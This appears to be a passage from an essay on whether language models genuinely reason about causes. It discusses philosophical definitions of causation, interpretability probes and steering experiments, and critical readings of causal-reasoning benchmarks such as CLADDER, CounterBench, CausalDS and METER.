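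Even once we settle the definition, the verdict depends on which variables we include. If we leave out the variables that record whose rock hits, the bottle example has the same equations as the firing squad, and nothing in them distinguishes Suzy from Billy. Whoever builds the model has to know that the order of the hits matters.

People's judgments about causes also depend on what is normal. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the person's survival, but it counts as a cause under the earlier versions of the definition. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded from problems like this that structural equations alone are not enough, and added a theory of what normally happens. Researchers are still revising the definition. *A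 Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites a 2025 extension to systems that involve chance. Halpern writes that he knows of no way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the best we can do is show that it is useful.

### A test with neuron diagrams

Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) tested chatbots on cases like these in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*. A neuron diagram consists of circles that either fire or stay silent. Arrows show which circles make others fire, and lines ending in a dot show which ones block others. In the simplest pre-emption diagram, C and A both fire. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. A would make E fire through B, but C blocks B. C therefore causes E to fire, while A is an unused backup, much like Billy.

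The researchers described 25 such diagrams in words, stating which events would lead to or block which others. They asked whether the last event occurs and what causes it to occur or not. Nine come from a book by Paul and Hall, and the rest are mostly variations on them. Besides pre-emption, the diagrams include double prevention, in which one event stops another that would have stopped the outcome.

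The researchers took Paul and Hall's intuitive verdicts as correct for the diagrams in the book and relied on their own intuitions for the others. They also devised a definition of cause that gives the same answers for every diagram. Roughly, we remove the candidate cause, but keep silent any neurons that were actually blocked on other routes, and see whether the outcome disappears. This is close to holding Billy's miss fixed. However, they found the definition by trying out possible definitions on these diagrams, so its agreement with their answers is not independent evidence that the answers are right.

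GPT-3.5, which they tested first in 2023, found the correct causes in one diagram. The later models all did better, though o3-mini was fully correct on only two:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023–24) | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (2025) | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 2 | 11 | 12 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because GPT-4 could write out its reasoning, while the 2025 models had to give only the earliest causes in a sentence or two. The researchers suspect this may explain o3-mini's poor result. In the simple pre-emption diagram, o3-mini named both C and A, so it counted the unused backup as a cause.

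Some answers named the right causes but made mistakes about how things worked, which a grader who looked only at the named causes would have missed. GPT-4 correctly traced E to C and D, but it said that A had prevented B, when C had. Gemini also named C, but when the researchers asked what would happen if something from outside stopped D, it said that A would bring about E through B. This was wrong because C was still firing and so still blocked B.

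With 25 questions, a score of 13 is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about a third to 70%, even if we treat the diagrams as a random sample, which they are not. The paper also prints two sets of Gemini's answers to the same question about nine of the diagrams, and the earliest causes Gemini named differ for four of them. The gap between Gemini's 14 and DeepSeek's 10 therefore means little. The researchers tested no people for comparison, and they present the results as an illustration of their method. The test does show that some of the models, all of which are now old, could get the verdict right in several cases that philosophers find difficult, even without the story. The models did worse on the most complicated diagrams.

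Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, ran a much larger test, with 1,093 short stories and yes-or-no questions about whether one event caused another. Models released between 2023 and early 2025 scored between 55% and 65% without special help. Since 54% of the correct answers were "yes", always answering yes would have scored almost as well as the weakest model. But four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged only 66%. The correct answers come from majority opinion in earlier experiments, and a story on which people split 51 to 49 counts the same as one on which they all agreed. A low score can therefore mean that a model reasons badly about causes, or only that its judgments about blame and norms differ from those of a narrow majority.

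### Checking a machine's explanation

These disputes suggest four checks to make once a machine has proposed an explanation. Thinking of a cause that nobody has considered is a separate ability. Suppose a shop's website ran smoothly on Thursday but crashed on Friday, and a chatbot says it crashed because traffic was high.

- Does the answer fit the contrast? If traffic was just as high on Thursday, it doesn't explain why the site crashed on Friday instead. A useful test is to change the contrast and see whether the machine changes its answer appropriately.
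- Are the counterfactuals right? We should ask what would have happened with less traffic, and also whether some backup cause, such as a faulty update due to install that evening, would have crashed the site anyway. With software we can sometimes run the experiment. Where we can't, the machine should say how uncertain it is. Gerstenberg warned in his interview with Stanford HAI that a prosecutor could show a jury one convincing simulation of an accident when a hundred others, with different endings, were possible.
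- Is everything in the answer relevant? The chatbot might add that the server runs on Linux, which could be true and still make no difference, like John Jones's pills.
- Does the dependence run in the right direction? Customers reload a page when it stops responding, so the crash may have caused the high traffic.

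## How to tell genuine reasoning from imitation

A chatbot could pass all four checks on the website crash by repeating an engineer's report of the same crash from its training text. It might still fail on a crash that nobody had written about. A critic can therefore accept every correct answer the chatbot gives and still deny that it *genuinely* reasons about causes. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about what genuine reasoning requires beyond correct answers.

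### Whether good answers are enough

Some philosophers think that a system is reasoning if its answers stay correct across enough varied cases. This view goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a judge could tell a machine from a person in typed conversation. The best argument for it is that we already judge people this way. Examiners pass a medical student who can diagnose unfamiliar patients, even though they don't know what happened in her brain.

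In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that would pass Turing's test. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and sends the next line. Block thought that the only intelligence involved was the programmers'. A similar table could list every causal question up to a certain length, with the correct answers. Asked what share of patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone, the machine would return 70% without multiplying anything. If this machine doesn't reason, then reasoning requires the right kind of internal process as well as correct answers.

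Nobody could build such a table. With only ten sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, it would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was asking what intelligence is. But size limits what real systems can memorise. Ten variables can influence one another in about 4 × 10^18 different ways, even without causal loops. That is about four million times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model. A model that answered correctly for structures drawn at random from this collection could not have memorised them one by one.

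A model that passes a test might still be using a shortcut. If most of the treatments in the test help patients, a model that always assumes treatment helps would score well but be wrong about a harmful drug. Its score wouldn't reveal the problem, but examining how it reached its answers might. This is a better reason to care about the internal process than any intuition about Block's machine, because it concerns how a system will behave in cases that nobody has tested.

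Defenders of the behavioural view can object that we don't know exactly how people reason either, and that a machine might do the same job by other means. That is a good objection to requiring a humanlike process, but it has less force against the weaker requirement that something inside the system represent the parts of the case and that the answer depend on that representation.

### Whether reasoning takes understanding

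John Searle argued in 1980 that following a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined sitting in a room and using an English rulebook to answer questions written in Chinese. His answers are excellent, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Unlike Block's argument, Searle's doesn't depend on the program being a crude lookup table. Some philosophers add that words get their meaning through a body that sees and handles things. On that view, a system that has encountered the word "push" only in text doesn't know what pushing is.

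In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about abduction, which means forming a hypothesis because it would explain an observation. For example, a person who comes home to a wet lawn may infer that it rained. They argue that language models don't do this, but appear to because their training text contains so many explanations by people. A model trained only on astrology would give astrological answers, and it could not check them against the world unless someone connected it to other systems. They think this need for other systems proves their point.

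A child taught only astrology would probably give astrological answers too, and doctors depend on laboratories to check their diagnoses. The usual reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese, and the argument continues.

But much causal reasoning doesn't seem to need a body. Anyone who has the hospital's table and the assumption about severity can work out the 70% without meeting a patient. A body, or at least some way to run experiments, matters more for discovery. If a system correctly works out the effects of its actions, those effects will be the same whether or not it understands anything. That is a good reason to leave understanding out of the definition when the question is about risk, even if Searle is right.

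### Three criteria

Genuine causal reasoning, in the sense used here, has to meet three criteria, each of which calls for a different kind of evidence:

- The answers follow the causal structure of the case. To test this, we can change the structure while keeping the wording almost the same, for example by having the hospital's doctors assign treatment by coin toss. The answers should change when the structure does. They should stay the same if we only turn the hospital into a garage.
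- The ability carries over to new structures. Lampinen and colleagues tested this when they removed from training every structure in which D influenced E. Outsiders rarely know what is in a commercial model's training text, so they have to invent structures that are unlikely to be in it.
- The answers come from internal states that represent the structure. Here the evidence has to come from inside the model.

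Block's table meets only the requirement to follow the structure. It can handle only the structures that the programmers entered, and nothing in it stands for severity or treatment. Real models may meet each requirement to some degree, or only in some subjects.

### Reading a model's internal states

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from those numbers, without changing the model. If the probe works on text it was not trained on, the hidden states contain information about that fact or something correlated with it.

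*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to test whether models distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones. The researchers took matched sentences from *Shades of Zero* (2025), a psychological study. In one set, someone chills a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (nonsense). For each pair of categories, the researchers subtracted one sentence's hidden state from the other's and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction in the space of hidden states. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction.

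Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) reports that these directions separated even improbable from impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy in models with at least two billion parameters. The probabilities that models assign to sentences are a worse guide. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that under some conditions every model they tested did worse than chance. The models gave a higher probability to a brake issuing a parking ticket than to a merely unlikely event.

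The directions also worked on pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The two sentences in each pair contain the same words, so a method that only reacted to particular words could not have told them apart.

Lepori and colleagues then used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. These are some of their examples, with predictions from Google's Gemma-2-9B:

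| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Lepori told Brown that the models had encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". That seems fair as a claim about causal facts, but a model can encode the fact that fire doesn't cool drinks without being able to work out what would happen in an unfamiliar case.

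### Causal Tongue-Tie

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, went further and looked for correct causal answers that models contain but do not give. Their questions came from CLADDER, a collection of short causal puzzles that has its own flaws. They focused on 80 anti-commonsense questions, whose stories contradict what most people believe, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. These questions should separate a model that follows the story from one that repeats what it has read. They trained their probe on ordinary questions, where the story agrees with common sense, and then applied it to the anti-commonsense ones.

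Ding and Zhang tested Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time on every model, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. They concluded that the models often encode the correct answer but don't output it. If that is right, tests that score only models' answers can underestimate the models.

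However, the two scores probably don't measure the same thing. For each question, the researchers made a counterpart with cause and effect swapped, so one version asks whether smoking causes lung cancer and the other asks whether lung cancer causes smoking. The probe's task seems to have been to tell these versions apart. Its score of 99.4% on one model is 159 out of 160, which is possible with 80 questions and their 80 counterparts but not with 80 questions alone. The yes-or-no score covers only the 80 original questions. The correct answer to just over half of them is "no", so the answers presumably depend on more than which event the question presents as the cause.

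A probe could distinguish the two versions without detecting what is unusual about the story. Whether smoking causes lung cancer or prevents it, the influence runs from smoking to cancer, so common sense gives the right direction in both cases. The probe might also be responding to word order. Ding and Zhang concede that the question's format partly confounds their label.

To check whether wording affected the results, researchers in one study phrased the questions in five ways, including one in Chinese, and trained a separate probe for each. Every probe scored at least 95% on its own phrasing, but the average fell to 67% on the others, and several probes did no better than guessing. This suggests that much of what the probes had learned was specific to the phrasing.

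The researchers also wrote new cases that separate "A causes B" from "A and B have a common cause" and "A and B merely occur together". On these cases, which had the best controls, the probe and the stated answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were both right every time, so the gap between them disappeared. When the researchers left two of the six kinds of case out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8%, although the model still answered every question correctly. A probe can therefore miss information that a model has, as well as appear to detect information that the model lacks. The study's 97% is weak evidence that models have correct causal answers that they don't express.

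### Changing a concept and watching the answer

Even a probe that ignored wording would show only that a hidden state contains the information. The model might not use that information to produce its answer, since the text of the question alone can put it there. Reading a hidden state is an observation, which is the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy. To find out whether the model uses the information, we have to intervene by changing the hidden state and seeing whether the output changes.

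Ding and Zhang erased the main direction along which paired questions differed in the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions in a pair, while erasing a random direction did almost nothing. But the last layer comes just before the model chooses a word, so removing the main difference there should make the predictions more alike whatever that difference consists of. Pushing the hidden state along the same direction changed the accuracy of the answers by at most 2.5 percentage points.

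They also took 42 questions the model had got wrong and replaced the final hidden state with one from a similar question it had got right. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 when they used the state from a random question. At that depth, though, the replacement may carry little more than the other question's "yes" or "no".

Lepori and colleagues added their directions to a model's hidden states as it wrote. Without this steering, Gemma-2-2B continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". When steered towards the impossible, it produced "new song" and "video game". Other attempts failed. For example, when steered towards the improbable, the model still wrote about people measuring furniture with a tape measure. The researchers call these results preliminary. They compared them only with unsteered output, so steering in an unrelated direction might also have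 produced odd sentences.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides much stronger evidence, from Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in the hidden states that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the direction for "spider" was active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden states and left everything else alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

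Over 50 such two-step prompts, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, as we would expect if the model identifies the animal first and then looks up how many legs it has. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the direction for "ant" already contains some "6".

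Swapping France for China likewise changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Similar swaps were less reliable across a wider range of countries, months, animals and numbers. There, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did at double strength.

The study also includes a clear case of a model containing information that it does not use for a task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and found "Spanish" in its hidden states during four kinds of task, so a probe would have found it in all four. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model said French when asked to name the language, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

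Interventions can mislead too. They may put a model into a state it would never reach by itself, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. A failed swap is also hard to interpret, because the model may have a backup, like Billy's rock. Neither reading nor changing hidden states can settle Searle's question about understanding.

A model could chain together facts, such as that spiders have eight legs, without representing what causes what. Pearl's firing squad, in which a captain's signal makes two riflemen shoot a prisoner, would be a better test of causal reasoning. Researchers would first find the model's internal states for the signal, each shot and the prisoner's death. Switching off the state for the signal should stop both shots and save the prisoner. Switching off only the state for the first rifleman's shot should leave the signal and the second shot in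 place, and the prisoner should still die. A model that had stored only associations might instead infer from the missing shot that there was no signal, since the two always go together in the story. The researchers would then repeat the test with Pearl's inoculation problem, which has the same structure, and with structures that the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

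## How well current models infer effects and counterfactuals

Researchers can test whether a model's answers follow a causal structure by describing the structure in the question and asking what would happen if something changed. The hard part is ruling out easier ways for the model to get the answer.

### How CLADDER makes its questions

The best-known test of this kind is CLADDER, released in 2023, from which Ding and Zhang took their questions about smoking. A program writes the questions. The original collection had about 10,000, according to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025). According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts as a causal graph, which records what influences what, and a query about that graph at one of the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. A second program computes the answer using the formal rules of causal inference, and a template turns all of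 this into English. Every variable has two values, and every answer is yes or no.

In this style, the hospital example might become:

> Severity affects treatment and recovery. Treatment affects recovery. Among mild patients, 80% recover without treatment and 90% with it. Among severe patients, 40% recover without treatment and 50% with it. Half of all patients are severe. Will treating patients increase the chance of recovery?

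To answer properly, a model has to adjust for severity as before. This gives 60% without treatment and 70% with it, so the answer is yes.

In 2023, models did only slightly better than guessing, and CLADDER's creators doubted that language models could reason reliably about causes. Scores have since risen a great deal. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used the generator to make 9,866 new questions and gave them to several generations of OpenAI's models:

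| Model | Answering directly | With reasoning switched on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 did equally well on CLADDER's older sets, including one that replaces familiar nouns with nonsense words (94.1%) and one whose stories contradict common sense (95.2%). Its accuracy therefore didn't come only from memorized facts about familiar topics such as smoking.

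### Right answers without causal reasoning

Clarke and colleagues nevertheless think these scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning, because CLADDER's questions contain patterns that reveal the answers. In the hospital question above, the first two numbers are 80% and 90%. A model that only checks whether the second is larger will correctly answer yes while ignoring severity and the other three numbers. This method would fail if the treatment helped mild patients but did greater harm to severe ones. Such cases must be rare in CLADDER, because comparing the first two numbers gives the right answer to nearly every question about average effects, even when the question contains seven numbers.

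Questions about collider bias are easier still. A collider is a common effect of two causes, and looking only at cases where the effect occurred can make unrelated causes seem connected. If a ward admits only people with flu or a broken leg, every patient without flu has a broken leg, even though neither condition affects the other. CLADDER's collider questions describe a misleading correlation of this kind and ask whether one cause affects the other. The correct answer is always no, or always yes if the question asks whether one cause does *not* affect the other.

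To test how far such patterns go, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple program that combines many small decision trees. It received only features of each question, such as the number of characters, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether the word "increase" appeared. It correctly answered 87% of the questions held back from its training, more than GPT-5.6 Sol did when answering directly.

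Language models can learn the patterns too. Clarke and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters that had probably seen little or no CLADDER data, and they scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 CLADDER examples, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. CLADDER is widely available online, so commercial models may well have trained on it too. Clarke and colleagues mention another team that saw OpenAI's o4-mini produce CLADDER-style text without being asked to.

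This is enough to show that a high score on CLADDER doesn't prove much by itself. Clarke and colleagues go further and argue that the most likely explanation of the high scores is that the models exploit these patterns. Their own breakdown by type of question makes me doubt this:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
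| Average effect | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 58.6% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

Collider questions have the easiest shortcut in the collection, and the forest learned it perfectly. If commercial models had picked up CLADDER's patterns from their training text, the effect should be clearest here, but two of the three reasoning models did badly. In deterministic counterfactuals, such as the firing-squad questions, nothing happens by chance. The forest did no better than a coin toss on these, while the reasoning models were right about nine times in ten.

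Switching on reasoning also added 9 to 15 points to each model's overall score. We would expect this if the models were working the answers out, since recalling a memorised pattern should take little reasoning. None of this is conclusive, because a trained language model may find patterns that the forest's features miss, and reasoning might help a model apply a partly memorised shortcut.

### Deleting parts of the question

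Clarke and colleagues provide further evidence from CLADDER, whose questions each open with some background conditions and a description of the causal graph. They deleted these parts, separately and then together, before giving the questions to five frontier models. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, even though the questions have no formally correct answer without the graph.

They then removed the first, the second, or all of the probabilities that a proper calculation needs. This lowered scores more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues argue that a model doing formal causal reasoning should have dropped to 50%.

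I don't think that follows, because the models had to answer yes or no. If we delete the first two sentences of the hospital question, the remaining numbers are split by severity and treatment, so a sensible reader will guess that severity matters and work out the same answer. If we also delete the 80%, we can still see that treatment helps severe patients and that 90% of treated mild patients recover, so "yes" is still the more likely answer. Without any numbers, most people would guess that a hospital's treatment does more good than harm. In one version of CLADDER, the story is often enough to predict the answer.

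So these results could come from shortcuts, or from a model that reasons but fills gaps with plausible assumptions, as a person taking the test would. To distinguish the two, the test has to let the model reply that the question can't be answered, and mark it wrong if it answers anyway.

The most striking failures came from deleting single tokens. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly 100 times out of 100, but almost always got it wrong once "hard" was removed from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it started at 8%, and removing any of several unimportant tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. These changes would not affect someone who was doing the calculation. However, GPT-5.2 seems to have been answering without reasoning in this experiment. It gets 74.9% of such questions right that way, and 99.1% with reasoning. This sensitivity may therefore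 be limited to direct answers, and the experiment is worth repeating with reasoning switched on.

### The strange results on CounterBench

If models have learned only CLADDER's patterns, their success shouldn't carry over to a different test. Clarke and colleagues tried CounterBench, which another group produced independently. It has 1,200 yes-or-no counterfactual questions with made-up variable names, and guessing gives a score of 50%. Every commercial model they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%.

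GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell from 94.0% on CLADDER's deterministic counterfactuals to 50.3% on similar questions with similar phrasing. I find this score too low to be a believable measure of ability. Even a model that reasons poorly or relies on crude shortcuts should get some of the easy questions right, but nine runs, with models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, all scored within about two points of chance. This suggests that the models' replies were almost unrelated to the answer key.

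Faulty labels are one possible reason, though the labels can't be random, since the forest could predict them. Another is the prompt, which told the commercial models to answer in one word. A model that always says "no" because it thinks the description leaves the matter open will score 50% on a balanced test, however well it reasons. Most models were also close to guessing in CounterBench's original experiments, but they improved considerably when a prompting method led them through the problem step by step and let them backtrack, which is evidence that the questions aren't beyond them.

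The forest's 79.1% is also puzzling. Clarke and colleagues describe it as a case of transfer but don't make clear what data they trained the forest on. If they used only CLADDER, the forest did surprisingly well on CounterBench's counterfactuals, given that it was at chance on CLADDER's own. If they trained it on CounterBench, the score shows that CounterBench has patterns of its own and is not evidence about transfer.

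Someone could probably settle this in an afternoon by reading a few dozen of GPT-5.5's replies and its reasoning. Until then, I would put little weight on the CounterBench scores either way.

### Whether practice on generated problems transfers

Clarke and colleagues also tested the open models on CounterBench after training them on 4,000 CLADDER examples. All four scored about 50% before this training and between 59.2% and 71.5% after it. The largest model, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, did best.

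Training on questions from one generator helps with questions from another, at least for small models, but much less than it helps with new questions from the same generator. It isn't clear what transferred. The models may have learned something about counterfactuals, picked up phrases that the two tests share, or simply learned to commit to an answer. Clarke and colleagues cite another study in which models trained on simulated structural causal models made similarly large gains, but it did not investigate whether the gains came from reasoning or from shortcuts.

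Developers can generate unlimited artificial causal puzzles and check the answers automatically, so the puzzles suit reinforcement learning as mathematics and code do. It therefore matters whether skill at these puzzles transfers to real problems. Researchers could test this convincingly by training a model on the puzzles and then testing it on problems with different wording and real complications, such as problems drawn from an actual hospital's records.

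### New problems, with the option to decline

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) introduces a test that avoids several of CLADDER's weaknesses. A program builds a causal graph from smaller patterns, such as chains and confounders. A language model names the variables and writes a story about them, and an automatic audit compares the story with the graph. A structural causal model then generates a table of data. In the harder versions, the program replaces some variables with several noisy measurements and reveals the true values for only a few rows.

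The model being tested receives the story, the data, and a computer with statistical software but no internet access. It can analyse the records but can't run experiments. Other researchers have tested experimentation separately.

In one of the stories, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation washes away soil. The soil's permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both whether a field gets irrigated and how much soil it loses. The model has to list the variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion, or answer that the data don't identify the effect.

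The subsidy in this story is an instrument, a variable that influences the treatment but affects the outcome only through it. Fields with impermeable ground never get irrigated, whatever the subsidy, so the records can't show what irrigation would do to them. Without further assumptions, the records therefore can't determine the average effect over all fields. The most common reasoning error in the whole test was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, and an instrument was usually the reason for the mistake.

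Leban and colleagues gave two exams to twelve models, three times each. The realistic exam has 100 tasks in proportions based on real datasets, and the hard exam has 200 tasks that mostly use the noisiest data. The pass rates below cover only tasks that the researchers mark right or wrong, including those where the right response is to decline. The rankings also count numerical estimates.

| Model | Pass rate, realistic exam | Overall rank | Pass rate, hard exam | Overall rank |
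|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 1 | 90.4% | 4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 2 | 73.0% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 4 | 83.9% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 5 | 85.4% | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 11 | 69.0% | 11 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 12 | 47.4% | 12 |

(Claude Fable 5.1 refused some tasks on the realistic exam for safety reasons, which lowered its score. The researchers screened out such stories before drawing the hard exam.)

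Astra also had the best pass rate on the hard exam, but it placed fourth because models also had to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, and Astra's ranges were poor when the data were very noisy. All the models had trouble with this. About three quarters of their misses were ranges centred in the right place but too narrow. This is a serious statistical fault, but it has more to do with judging noise than with understanding cause and effect.

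A model can't pass these exams by remembering the answers, because the stories and data are new. Results stayed stable when the researchers changed the story and the names but kept the structure, so the particular familiar causes in a story don't seem to matter much. The option to decline solves the problem with Clarke and colleagues' deletions, because a model that fills every gap with a plausible guess will fail the unanswerable questions. A model that always declines will fail the rest.

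The design doesn't rule out every shortcut. Leban and colleagues have published the generator, so future models can be trained on its output, just as models may already have been trained on CLADDER. A model might also learn a rule of thumb such as "if there is an instrument and a hidden confounder, decline", which works for these stories but doesn't involve working out what can be identified. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping generators secret or always comparing language models with a simple program trained on the same data, and both would be useful here.

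The 96.1% is also based on only 34 questions, the realistic exam's only items of this kind. Astra tried each one three times and passed 98 of the 102 attempts, but repeating the same items doesn't show how it would do on others. It passed 32 of the 34 all three times. If we treat the items as a random sample, that result is compatible with Astra passing anywhere from about 81% to 98% of such items all three times. The hard exam has 97 such items, so its 90.4% is more informative.

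Even so, this is the best evidence that a current model can infer effects from a structure it hasn't seen before. It also suggests that CLADDER overstates some models' ability. GPT-5.5 scores about 95% on CLADDER with reasoning, but between 69% and 81% on these exams, though the tasks differ enough that the gap is only weak evidence.

Every model inferred the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. The models differed in how well they identified which questions could be answered from the graph. Some answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. Someone who asked such a model about a new drug could get a confident estimate even when the question was unanswerable, and would have no way to tell.

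Models can also err in the other direction, by failing to commit to a judgment. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports a test in which models labeled 100 counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional on something unstated. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92% of the time. It rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%. The same tendency might also explain the results on CounterBench, where models had to answer in one word and could not explain their doubts, but nobody has checked this.

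### Causes in ordinary text

The stories in CLADDER and CausalDS lay out the causal structure clearly so that a program can determine the right answer. Ordinary writing is less clear about what causes what. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 4,145 short passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. For a passage describing a heart attack, models must identify what cut off the blood supply to the patient's heart, predict what would happen if doctors performed a procedure to open the blocked artery, and judge whether less heart muscle would have died if the doctors had found the blockage at the first screening.

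GPT-5, released in August 2025, correctly answered 93.0% of the questions about stated causes, 82.2% of those about interventions and 72.1% of those about counterfactuals. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were within one percentage point of these. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%. To stop models from relying on memory, the researchers kept only pairs of events that three language models didn't recognise as cause and effect without the passage.

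Li and colleagues interpret the decline as a loss of skill at each step up Pearl's hierarchy. But their lowest level asks for a cause stated in the passage, which requires only careful reading and isn't association in Pearl's sense. For the two higher levels, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answer key, which people then edited. Predicting what would have happened to a patient from one paragraph allows more reasonable disagreement than finding a stated cause, and some of the decline may come from that disagreement.

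When models got questions about stated causes wrong, they tended to choose facts that were true but irrelevant, like the chatbot that blames a website crash on Linux. At the higher levels, their wrong answers more often departed from the passage.

Many of the what-if questions people ask have no answer key. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 of these from websites and forums, on subjects from planetary physics to the fall of empires. One example they discuss is what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. A good answer might describe slower growth of the mobile internet or the spread of some other portable device, so they graded the explanation instead of the conclusion.

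GPT-5.4 judged each answer by breaking it into a chain of claims and checking whether the text supported each causal link. It also graded the answer against criteria written for that question, such as whether it stuck to the premise, included the important mechanisms and expressed uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two grades. GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 64.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 59.1%.

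These figures are not the share of questions that the models got right, and it's hard to say what a good historian would score. The check on causal links concerns what the answer says, so a coherent story about a false mechanism could pass it. The judge also comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, but its final scores correlated fairly well with those of human graders (0.83, compared with 0.94 between the humans).

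The researchers also sorted the weak answers, those that scored below 60, by type of error. The most common error in every model was a gap in the causal chain, where the answer jumped from the premise to a distant consequence without explaining how one led to the other. This affected 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60% to 70% of the other five models'. Some answers also reverted to real-world conditions, for example by assuming something that the premise had removed. This happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the other models'.

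## Whether AI systems can find new causes and explanations

CausalDS gives a model a story from which it can work out what influences what. A doctor facing an unknown disease has no such story, so she has to guess what might be causing the illness and then test her guess. A system could be very good at reasoning about a causal structure that someone describes to it and still be unable to find an unknown cause in this way.

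The philosopher Charles Peirce called the guessing step abduction, as when someone infers rain from a wet lawn. Deduction reasons from a cause to its effects with certainty, and induction generalises from many cases. Floridi and colleagues separate weak abduction, which only produces a plausible hypothesis, from strong abduction, which picks the best of several. Strong abduction is close to what Gilbert Harman called "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. Either can go wrong, since a sprinkler may have wet the lawn, so discovery also requires some way of checking the guess.

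### Three arguments against machine discovery

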